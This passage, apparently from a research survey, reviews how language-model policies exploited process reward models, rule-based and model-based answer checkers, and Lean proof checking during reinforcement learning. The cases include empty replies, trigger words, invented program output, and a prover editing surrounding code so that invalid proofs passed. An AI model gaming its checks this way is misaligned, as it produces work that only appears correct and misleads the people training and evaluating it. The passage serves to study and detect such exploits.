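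The Qwen PRM had resisted the automated search for meaningless text that raises grades. On held-out solutions, 100 tokens of optimised text raised the small Skywork PRM's average grade from 0.305 to 0.924 but lowered the Qwen PRM's from 0.287 to 0.245. The search could only add text to a faulty solution, so the faulty step remained and could keep the minimum step grade low. During training, the policy could omit the faulty step along with the rest of the solution.

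The Skywork run shows that the grade could rise to several times its original level without any comparable gain in correctness. It does not show that the PRM prevented the policy from learning, because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was almost certain to have low accuracy on a few dozen competition problems, whatever the reward. In the *VeriGate* experiments, the same model solved none of the AIME 2024 problems even after GRPO training with an answer checker. The Qwen run is a clearer failure, because the policy stopped attempting the problems.

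### How the rule for combining scores shapes the failure

| Experiment | How the reward combined step scores | Correctness also rewarded? | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sum | On every problem | Many short steps with little content |
| Cheng and colleagues, summed | Sum | In one run, on a tenth of problems | Plans without calculations |
| Cheng and colleagues, PURE with PRM only | Approximate minimum | No | Empty or irrelevant replies |
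| *VeriGate*, PRM for every group | Product | No | Long, orderly, wrong solutions |
| *Reward Under Attack*, Skywork | Last step | No | Elaborate, wrong solutions |
| *Reward Under Attack*, Qwen | Minimum | No | One opening sentence |

Adding up a process reward model's (PRM's) step scores tends to reward a policy for writing more, while taking the lowest score tends to reward it for making fewer claims. Two teams using different PRMs found that policies rewarded by the lowest score ended up writing almost nothing. This did not happen when the reward was the last step's score from the Skywork PRM. That PRM estimates the chance of success, so it should be less likely to give a high grade to a solution that has barely begun.

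The rule for combining step scores does not fully explain these failures. A product should discourage long solutions at least as much as a minimum does, yet the hacked solutions in *VeriGate* were long. Its ungated version with summed scores also kept GSM8K accuracy at 67.7%, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' experiments training collapsed within 25 steps when rewards were summed. These experiments used different PRMs, policies and methods of normalising the rewards. Cheng and colleagues' runs with the minimum also failed, though later. Summing is therefore a serious risk with some PRMs, but the evidence does not support their broader view that it is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs.

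Rewarding correct answers does not always stop the policy from exploiting the scorer, either. It helps most when the policy can't get more reward by ignoring correctness. Gao and colleagues rewarded every correct answer and still saw accuracy collapse, because the policy could get far more reward from empty steps. Cheng and colleagues found that adding a correctness reward for a tenth of the answers helped under the minimum rule but not when step rewards were summed. *VeriGate* added a correctness bonus to every step reward on every problem, but raising the bonus's weight did not consistently help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

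These failures were all hard to predict from a PRM's results on fixed solutions. Agrawal and colleagues argue that researchers should judge PRMs by the policies they help to train, because they see training as the main use for PRMs. Such a test takes far more computation than a benchmark, and its result depends on the policy, the combining rule and the length of the run. For example, Cheng and colleagues' PRM would have passed a test that ended after 200 training steps but failed one that ran for 300.

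In the PRM-only runs, Cheng and colleagues could see when hacking began because they also recorded correctness, although they did not use it as a reward. Developers training on questions without known answers could not make that check. The PRM's grade kept rising, so anyone who watched only that grade would have had no reason to stop.

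## Training experiments with checkers that know the reference answer

The process reward models above gave high grades to empty replies and padding. An answer checker should reward such responses only if they contain the right answer. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most open reasoning models now depend on it. Many researchers expected it to be hard to exploit. A rule-based checker is a fixed program with no learned bias toward a particular style, so the only obvious way to earn reward is to give the correct answer. Gupta and Joshi note that Cui and colleagues called exact matching unhackable, and that an earlier survey presented RLVR as having effectively eliminated reward hacking.

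A reference answer also helps when the checker is a language model. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,000 solutions, half of them correct. Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of the solutions correctly with the reference answer and 78.9% without it.

The checker still has to decide whether two differently written answers mean the same thing, and it can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

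### Correct answers that the rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers from open training projects. The Verl checker mostly compares text, while the Qwen and Hugging Face checkers can also interpret mathematical notation. The team took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets, collected solutions from several models, and had GPT-4o judge whether each final answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of these judgements and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

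All three checkers had a *precision* of about 99% or more, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. Their *recall*, or true positive rate, was lower. The table shows recall on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
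| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

The paper's headline 86% average recall therefore describes only the simplest checker. Recall was also lower for stronger policies. Huang and colleagues suggest that only strong models solve the more complex problems, whose answers are harder to compare using rules. On a dataset of general science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

In one example, the reference answer for an angle was π/4, and the rules marked the policy's answer of 45° as wrong. If a group of four solutions has the answers π/4, π/4, 45° and π/3, the checker rewards only the first two, so GRPO discourages the correct 45° as strongly as the incorrect π/3.

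A policy can learn to avoid degrees, so this kind of error may do little lasting harm. It's worse if the checker rejects every correct solution to a problem. If a checker wrongly rejects 7% of correct solutions at random, almost every problem still provides a useful signal, but if that 7% consists of all the correct solutions to certain problems, the policy never earns a reward on those problems.

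### Letting a model review the rejections

Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid checker, in which a language model reviews only the answers that the Hugging Face rules reject. Adding the model can't lower recall, because every answer the rules accept is still accepted, but it can add false positives. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model as the reviewer, recall on DeepScaleR rose from 93.5% to 96.8%, and precision fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

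They tested whether this helped in training by running GRPO on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction tuning. Each training step used 1,024 DeepScaleR problems with eight solutions per problem. The policy averaged 41.0% on six maths benchmarks before training, 55.0% after training with the rules alone, and 57.3% with the hybrid. The hybrid took 25.7% more training time, but the policy trained with the rules alone did not catch up even with longer training.

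These figures compare the best saved version from each run. More than a third of the 2.3-point gain comes from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems on which accuracy rose from 15.3% to 20.4%.

### A more accurate checker that failed in training

To improve the reviewer, Huang and colleagues then had the same 1.5-billion-parameter model write judgements, kept those that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 of them. They also tried two existing checkers. One, general-verifier, is another fine-tuned generative model with 1.5 billion parameters. The other, from *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is a 3-billion-parameter discriminative model, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning.

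The precision and recall in this table cover only answers that the Hugging Face rules had not accepted, so they are lower than the figures for all answers.

| Reviewer added to the rules | Precision | Recall | Policy's average accuracy | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 68% | 49% | 57.3% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 55.6% | Yes |
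| general-verifier | 90% | 86% | 57.0% | No |
| xVerify 3B | 90% | 78% | Not reported | No |

Fine-tuning had made the checker more accurate, but the policy trained with it did worse. To find out why, the team sampled 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, had the policy solve them, and asked GPT-4o to judge the answers. Until about step 450, the training reward stayed close to the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted. The reward then surged, while GPT-4o's acceptance rate eventually fell steeply and training collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text instead of an answer, and the checker accepted these responses even though it had been given the correct answer.

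The same checker failed on two other training sets. After training on Skywork-OR1, the policy reached 55.5% with the checker and 58.7% with the rules alone. After training on general science questions, its score on one test fell from 36.4% to 35.9% with the checker and rose to 41.4% with the rules alone.

With xVerify as the reviewer, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7% at step 550, with no sign of collapse. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend discriminative checkers like xVerify. They suggest that a generative checker's written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. In a separate test, short misleading strings made every generative checker accept some wrong answers, but the xVerify models almost never did.

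The training experiments provide only limited evidence for this recommendation. The xVerify model is twice the size of the checker that failed, and it was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of writing out a judgement. The policy didn't exploit general-verifier either, even though that checker is both generative and fine-tuned. It also didn't exploit the original DeepSeek model, which had shown weaknesses in the separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not capable enough to find these weaknesses. Every training run started from the same Qwen2.5-7B model, so a stronger policy might exploit checkers that look safe here.

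### Errors planted in a perfect checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) started with a perfect checker and added known kinds of errors. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could always measure true accuracy.

They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used 64 new questions with four solutions to each. The table shows accuracy on 500 separate questions.

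| How the checker erred | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of the correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any solution containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
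| Accepted any solution containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the analysis by Rad and colleagues predicts, but OLMo still finished 13.5 points behind when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Most rejections that followed a pattern did little to hinder learning. When the checker rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo got around the rule by inserting repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

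False positives that the policy could trigger did much more damage. When the trigger was the word "Certainly", training plateaued. The policy began its solutions with the word and still calculated mostly correctly, but once nearly every solution earned full reward, the four solutions in a group no longer differed in reward, which left no signal for further improvement.

With "python", the policy went beyond inserting the word and wrote computer code that it could not run, then made up the output. In one example, it gave −33.054 when the correct answer was 79.637. The reward had reinforced a way of answering that replaced the calculation, and accuracy collapsed.

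### Why a trigger's frequency and payoff matter

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues measured how solutions containing a phrase perform under the perfect checker. For a phrase t, they average the true advantages of all solutions that contain it:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^{*},$$

where S_t is the set of those solutions and A*ᵢ is the advantage that solution i would get from a perfect checker. They call C(t) the *conditional advantage*. In a group with two right and two wrong solutions, the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If a phrase appears in one right solution and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is −1/3.

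They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, one per run. These four show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Solutions containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases tend to appear in correct solutions. As the policy learns to calculate, it uses them more often, until every solution earns the false reward and progress stops.

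The other two phrases have nearly the same conditional advantage, but their runs ended at 89% and 2%. Both phrases are more common in wrong solutions, so learning to calculate makes them rarer while the false reward makes them more common. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how often the phrase appears, because training can favour a phrase only when some solutions in a group contain it and others do not. With four solutions per group, this happens in about 22% of groups for "let me verify" and 42% for "reason step by". The rarer phrase, "let me verify", disappeared, while "reason step by" became dominant and the policy ended up repeating its instructions without answering.

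An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote the trigger word "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker were perfect. But the checker's initial false positive rate predicted harm less consistently for single words than for three-word phrases. "Python" caused OLMo to collapse even though the initial rate was very low.

How often the trigger is rewarded matters too. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy hardly exploited it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends only on true correctness, not on how often the checker gives a reward. A simpler explanation is that a correct solution always earns the reward, so once the policy solves more than half of the problems, solving them earns more on average than a trigger that works half the time.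 At the start, when accuracy was around 20%, the trigger would have earned more, so it probably also mattered that the policy rarely used it then.

A lower error rate can even lead to a worse policy. The checker that accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one treated overestimates and underestimates alike. When Egashira and colleagues removed one side of this range, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers and J rose, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. The likely reason is that the reward now pushed their answers consistently in one direction.

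Using the perfect checker for one step in ten let most runs that would have plateaued improve after a delay, but preventing collapse required using it for half the steps. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

The main patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But the instruction-tuned model, which could already produce nearly correct answers, collapsed under most versions of the checker that accepted near misses, while the base models had only plateaued under those versions. All of these results come from one arithmetic task with planted errors, whereas real checkers can have several interacting weaknesses.

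### Exact checks of the wrong thing

A checker can also apply its rules correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) showed this with logic puzzles. The policy reads descriptions of several trains and must find a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tests only whether the rule labels every listed train correctly, so a policy can pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one, without finding a general rule.

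One experiment compared two copies of the same model, one trained with this checker and the other with a stricter checker that renamed the trains before testing the rule. From the middle of training, the first copy's reward increasingly overstated its true performance. For the second copy, the gap between reward and true performance stayed near zero.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues studied a non-mathematical task where a program can compute the exact quality of an explanation. A policy must explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked an action, citing the relevant features from a list of ten. The program finds every smallest set of features that settles the decision, and the true score rewards explanations that cite the features that matter and leave out the rest.

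The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models with deliberately flawed verifiers and recorded the true score throughout. One verifier gave full credit if the cited features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalize unnecessary ones, so the policy learned to cite almost everything. On new cases, this verifier gave the policy's explanations a score of 0.940, while their true score had fallen from 0.731 before training to 0.667. Training with the exact score raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

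Over-strict verifiers usually weakened learning without leading the policy to exploit their errors. One kind sometimes misidentified the features the policy had cited and scored its explanations too low. With an error rate of 5% per feature, the true score still reached 0.821, but at 30% it ended at 0.641.

Another strict verifier used an outdated version of the access rules. It scored explanations far too low but ranked them almost correctly. The low scores did little harm because GRPO-style training cancels out a reduction shared by the whole group. The policy reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs.

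Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that over-lenient verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as over-strict ones, after adjusting for how often each verifier prefers the worse of two explanations and how many training steps carry any signal. They reach this ratio even though the policy trained on the strict verifier with 30% errors finished slightly below the one trained on the lenient verifier. When the team repeated the experiments with different software and models, the lenient verifier above still did harm on average in every run, but the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. They could not explain the difference.

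### Does accuracy on a fixed test predict training results?

Accuracy on a fixed test helps to identify very weak checkers. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on maths problems with GRPO, using rewards from different checkers. The table shows the four language models they used as judges, with the effects as Gupta and Joshi interpret them.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Accuracy on its harder version | Effect on the policy |
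|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 33.9% | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1% | 51.5% | Worse than before training |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 72.4% | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 84.3% | Better |

With only two judges on each side, the dividing line could lie anywhere between 81% and 92%, and it may differ for other policies.

The two harmful judges also show that average accuracy can be a poor guide to how errors affect training. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the judges with 61% and 81% accuracy have J values of about 0.22 and 0.62. Because both values are positive, the policy should have improved slowly if the errors were random. It got worse, so either the errors were not random or the judges were less accurate on this policy's solutions than on VerifyBench.

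Above that level, better test accuracy may bring only a small benefit. The xVerify models learned from solutions by many language models, with extra examples of the same answer written in different ways. On the maths part of their test set, the 3-billion-parameter version judged 96.2% of solutions correctly, compared with 86.7% for Math-Verify, Hugging Face's rule-based checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, a policy trained with rewards from xVerify scored only 0.8 points higher than one trained with rewards from Math-Verify. Such a small gain is plausible if most of the extra accuracy comes from accepting unusual formats, which a policy can learn to avoid.

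Developers may learn more from tests for particular errors. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often a verifier preferred the worse of two prepared explanations, and whether it scored too high or too low. These measurements helped predict the kind of failure, but not its size. Gupta and Joshi report that, on programming tasks, an audit of 16 sampled programs per task predicted where weak unit tests would reward wrong code. They also report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removes about half of those false rewards.

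Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tests checkers by adapting *fuzzing*, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to find bugs. Ray's version systematically creates wrong answers, for example by giving two contradictory answers or leaving out the final one, and compares how a loose and a strict checker judge them. In the maths test, a deliberately weak checker that accepted the first matching number anywhere in a solution passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero.

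In a similar test, Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong cases. In all ten, the text contained the correct value but not the marked final answer that Ray required, so the errors were more a disagreement about what counts as an answer than a mathematical mistake. A stricter replacement rejected all 60 but could read fewer formats. Ray used simple search programs instead of a language model, so the experiments show that such programs can find these bugs quickly when repeatedly rewarded, but not that a real policy would.

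### What to report about a checker

Gupta and Joshi's survey, published in October 2026, proposes a reporting protocol so that results from different studies can be compared. In practical terms, it asks researchers to:

- name the checker and its version, explain how it extracts answers and which formats it covers, and describe the grader used for the final evaluation separately;
- measure false positives and false negatives on the policy's own solutions, both at the start and at the end of training;
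- say whether the errors are random or systematic, and test any model-based checker with deliberately misleading answers;
- record a trusted measure of correctness beside the training reward;
- report the final version of the policy as well as the best one, repeat runs with different random seeds, and give accuracy for several attempts as well as for one;
- test more than one family of models, and include comparison runs with random rewards or rewards for format alone;
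- use benchmarks released after the model's training data was collected, check for leaked problems, and break results down by problem and category;
- check the reference answers, and release the checker's verdicts and the code;
- filter any training examples copied from another model by true correctness, so that the policy does not inherit its tricks;
- compare rewards with known answers when the training method itself uses none.

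The call for several model families is important because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model, and results from Qwen models do not always carry over to other families. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the checker made no errors. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy collapsed when the checker did so on 30%.

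Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the benchmark may have been in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for only 3.8%. A flawed checker can therefore appear to work well when the policy can already recall many of the answers.

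## Reports from large training runs and from the checking of proofs

Most of the policies in these experiments were small enough for researchers to train several versions and compare them. Developers of the largest models rarely publish such comparisons. Their reports describe training at a realistic scale, but often cover only one run, and the developers decide which failures to mention.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 avoided learned rewards

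The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Gupta and Joshi note that the model popularised combining rule-based rewards with GRPO. For maths problems, DeepSeek rewarded a correct final answer in the required format and used neither an ORM nor a PRM. It explained in its report that learned reward models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes extra resources and complicates the process.

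The report also gives reasons specific to PRMs. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and its correctness is hard to judge because automatic labels were not good enough and human labelling does not scale. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but judged that they helped training too little to justify the added computation.

These reasons fit the collapses in the controlled experiments with PRM rewards. But DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts without giving results from the failed runs, so readers cannot tell how it combined the step scores or whether a method such as clipping would have helped. DeepSeek-R1 shows that a developer can train a strong reasoning model without a learned scorer for maths, but not that a learned scorer would have failed.

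### A trained grader for written proofs

An answer checker cannot grade a proof, because there is no final answer to compare. Ten months after DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek returned to a learned grader for such problems. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and a verifier that grades them without a reference solution. They had found that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws, the same leniency that Hard2Verify measured.

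The team collected 17,503 contest problems that ask for a proof and had an earlier DeepSeek model attempt them. Experts scored a sample of the proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound overall but with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fatally flawed. The team then trained the verifier to write an analysis of a proof's faults and then give a score. For an expert score s and a verifier score s′, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, provided the verifier's output used the required format.

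Under this reward, the verifier can earn full reward on a proof that deserves 0 by giving it 0 and inventing a fault. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the analyses too, and trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average grade for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's grades were also used in the training reward, part of the rise may reflect its biases.

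The proof generator also learned to assess its own work. When the team asked an earlier version to write a proof and judge it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. In training, the generator had to follow each proof with an analysis and a score of its own. Apart from the format check, its reward was

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m ,$$

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the grade for the quality of its analysis. A fatally flawed proof earns nothing if the generator calls it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the generator describes the flaws accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the best strategy is to find and repair faults before finishing.

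Both parts of the reward depend on the verifier. If the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, the generator gets the highest reward by also calling the proof perfect.

### Keeping the verifier ahead of the generator

A verifier may miss a stronger generator's subtler mistakes in a single attempt. Shao and colleagues respond by spending more computation on proofs that are hard to check and using the results to retrain the verifier. Their automatic labelling works as follows:

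1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier assesses it m times, and the analysis counts only if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least k confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

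If one analysis has a 5% chance of finding a real fault, 64 independent analyses have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. More analyses do not help if the verifier never recognises the fault. The procedure would then label the flawed proof correct and train the next verifier to make the same mistake.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human marking completely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

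For the hardest competition problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Human experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 checks, and on the others the generator usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

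The human marking makes these results fairly convincing. A separate comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems is weaker evidence because the team's own verifier marked the proofs. Only DeepSeek's generator had trained on that verifier's grades, which also weakens the comparison. The team did not compare its method with training against a fixed verifier, so the results don't show how much updating the verifier helped.

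### Rejecting a proof for one confirmed error

Shao and colleagues rely on the idea that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. OSVerify, the method by Nie and colleagues that beat repeated verdicts in the benchmark results above, uses the same idea. One model, the proposer, looks for possible errors in the full solution, then in each half and each quarter, always with the whole solution as input. A second model, the validator, decides whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

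The validator judges each proposed error 16 times. The solution's rejection score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error receives:

$$\text{rejection score}=\max_{e}\,P(\text{error } e \text{ is real and serious}).$$

The system rejects a solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold, however good the rest of the solution looks. The validator therefore has to be very reliable. If it has an independent 1% chance of wrongly confirming each false alarm, a correct proof with ten false alarms has almost a 10% chance of being rejected.

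Nie and colleagues also trained a validator with GRPO. For correct solutions, they labelled every proposed error as a false alarm. For wrong solutions, they gave an untrained validator the reference answer and kept only the errors it rated serious in at least three of five attempts. The table compares the shares of wrong solutions rejected, with gpt-oss-120b as the scorer and the same 5% limit on false rejections.

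| Benchmark | Repeated verdicts on the whole solution | OSVerify | OSVerify with the trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| H2V | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On average, OSVerify reduced the number of wrong solutions that people would still have to review by 46%, or 57% with the trained validator. These figures match the results for gpt-oss-120b, but with gpt-5-mini the average reduction without training was about 35%.

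Suppose 5% of a system's solutions to research problems are correct. At the rejection rates for FirstProof-Eval, an expert would read about 13.8 solutions to find each correct one after repeated verdicts, 9.4 after OSVerify and 8.5 with the trained validator. The method saves a lot of reading, but an expert still has to check the solutions it accepts.

### What the Lean kernel guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the *kernel* checks every inference. According to Gupta and Joshi, the survey that presented RLVR as having eliminated reward hacking argued that a policy cannot trick a proof checker.

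Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. That statement can still fail to express the intended problem, and the software around the kernel can report the result incorrectly.

A formal version of the Jeff and Brad problem might be "if x + 4x = 100, then 4x = 80". If a translator leaves out Brad's share and writes "if 4x = 100, then 4x = 100", the kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof, but the proof doesn't show how Jeff and Brad divide the money.

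### Proofs that passed with gaps in them

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to write Lean proofs. The model's 7-billion-parameter version found a bug in Lean's interface that let some unfinished proofs pass without the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected solutions among those DeepSeek claimed, one on the miniF2F benchmark and two on PutnamBench. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

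In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) later ran the same model on PutnamBench with an older version of Lean. They listed every axiom each accepted proof depended on, which reveals unproved gaps that a text search can miss. With 32 attempts per problem, this audit removed 4 false proofs from ordinary sampling and 11 from a tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19. More attempts gave the bug more chances to appear, but Vamshi and Yang do not conclude that tree search itself made the problem worse.

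A larger failure occurred while the Chinese company Meituan was training a 560-billion-parameter prover. According to *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), the share of training proofs that passed surged around step 80. The checking software confirmed that a proof compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit the surrounding code. The model had learned to use those edits to make invalid proofs pass.

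The team added a check that compares the structure of the submitted code with that of the original, then resumed training from step 80. To measure the effect, it had both versions of the model attempt 1,024 training problems.

| Checks applied | Trained with the loophole, step 100 | Trained after the repair, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| The proof compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
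| The surrounding code also passes the new check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Of the exploiting model's proofs that passed the first two checks, 71% failed the new one. Training with the repaired reward produced more valid proofs, although 29% of the second model's apparently good proofs still failed. Both models continued from the same point with different rewards, so this is close to a controlled comparison, which is rare in reports from large runs, but there was only one run of each. The new check was also both the reward and the final test, so any loophole it misses would inflate the 48.7%.

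The sudden rise in the pass rate alerted the team. A model that found a loophole gradually might not have drawn attention.

The kernel can contain bugs too. Lean's developers fixed one on 22 July 2026, after Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of another kernel bug, according to the official account quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report.

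That second bug also defeated comparator, which Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. In the release note, Lean's developers therefore advise anyone who needs to guard against malicious proofs to update both programs. These were deliberately constructed attacks, and neither incident shows that a policy found a kernel bug during training.

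### When the formal statement is wrong

Even a flawless kernel would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. At ICML 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues presented an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in all. Their automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, and a machine could prove the fault in 398 of them, for example with a counterexample.

The 13 versions overlap, one problem can trigger several warnings, and most findings only flag a risk, so these figures should not be read as the number of separate bad problems. For example, Lean defines 2 divided by 0 as 0, and 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers, so a formula can change meaning without causing an error. Half of the 398 proven faults came from one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files added unproved assumptions that a prover could simply cite.

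Faulty statements can raise or lower provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. On another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and correcting them lowered the provers' scores.

Similar faults would affect training. A statement that is too weak lets the policy earn reward for solving an easier problem, and an unprovable one yields no reward however well the policy reasons.

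Contradictory assumptions are another danger, because a prover can derive any conclusion from them. An example is 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, the impossible constraint that a PRM scored at 0.973. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a case in which a language model accepted a formal statement as faithful even though its assumptions contradicted each other. The team now replaces the conclusion with an unrelated one and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

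In *ProofPatch* (2026), such automatic tests caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements, although they were wrong about only two of the 47 statements they flagged. Most of the unfaithful statements they missed were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, so a reviewer had to compare them with the original text.

Human review also misses errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from that leading journal, translated into Lean and reviewed by people. Audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found translation mistakes in 11 of them. For seven others, the audits found that the published theorem was false without assumptions the paper had left out.

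These errors limit how far Lean can be used to grade ordinary solutions. Gupta and Joshi report a precision of 84.5% for a system that translates answers into Lean and then proves them, so about one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong.

### Checking the AI proofs of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had fully formalised the results in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems, published three results with Lean-checked proofs and held back a fourth until its check was finished.

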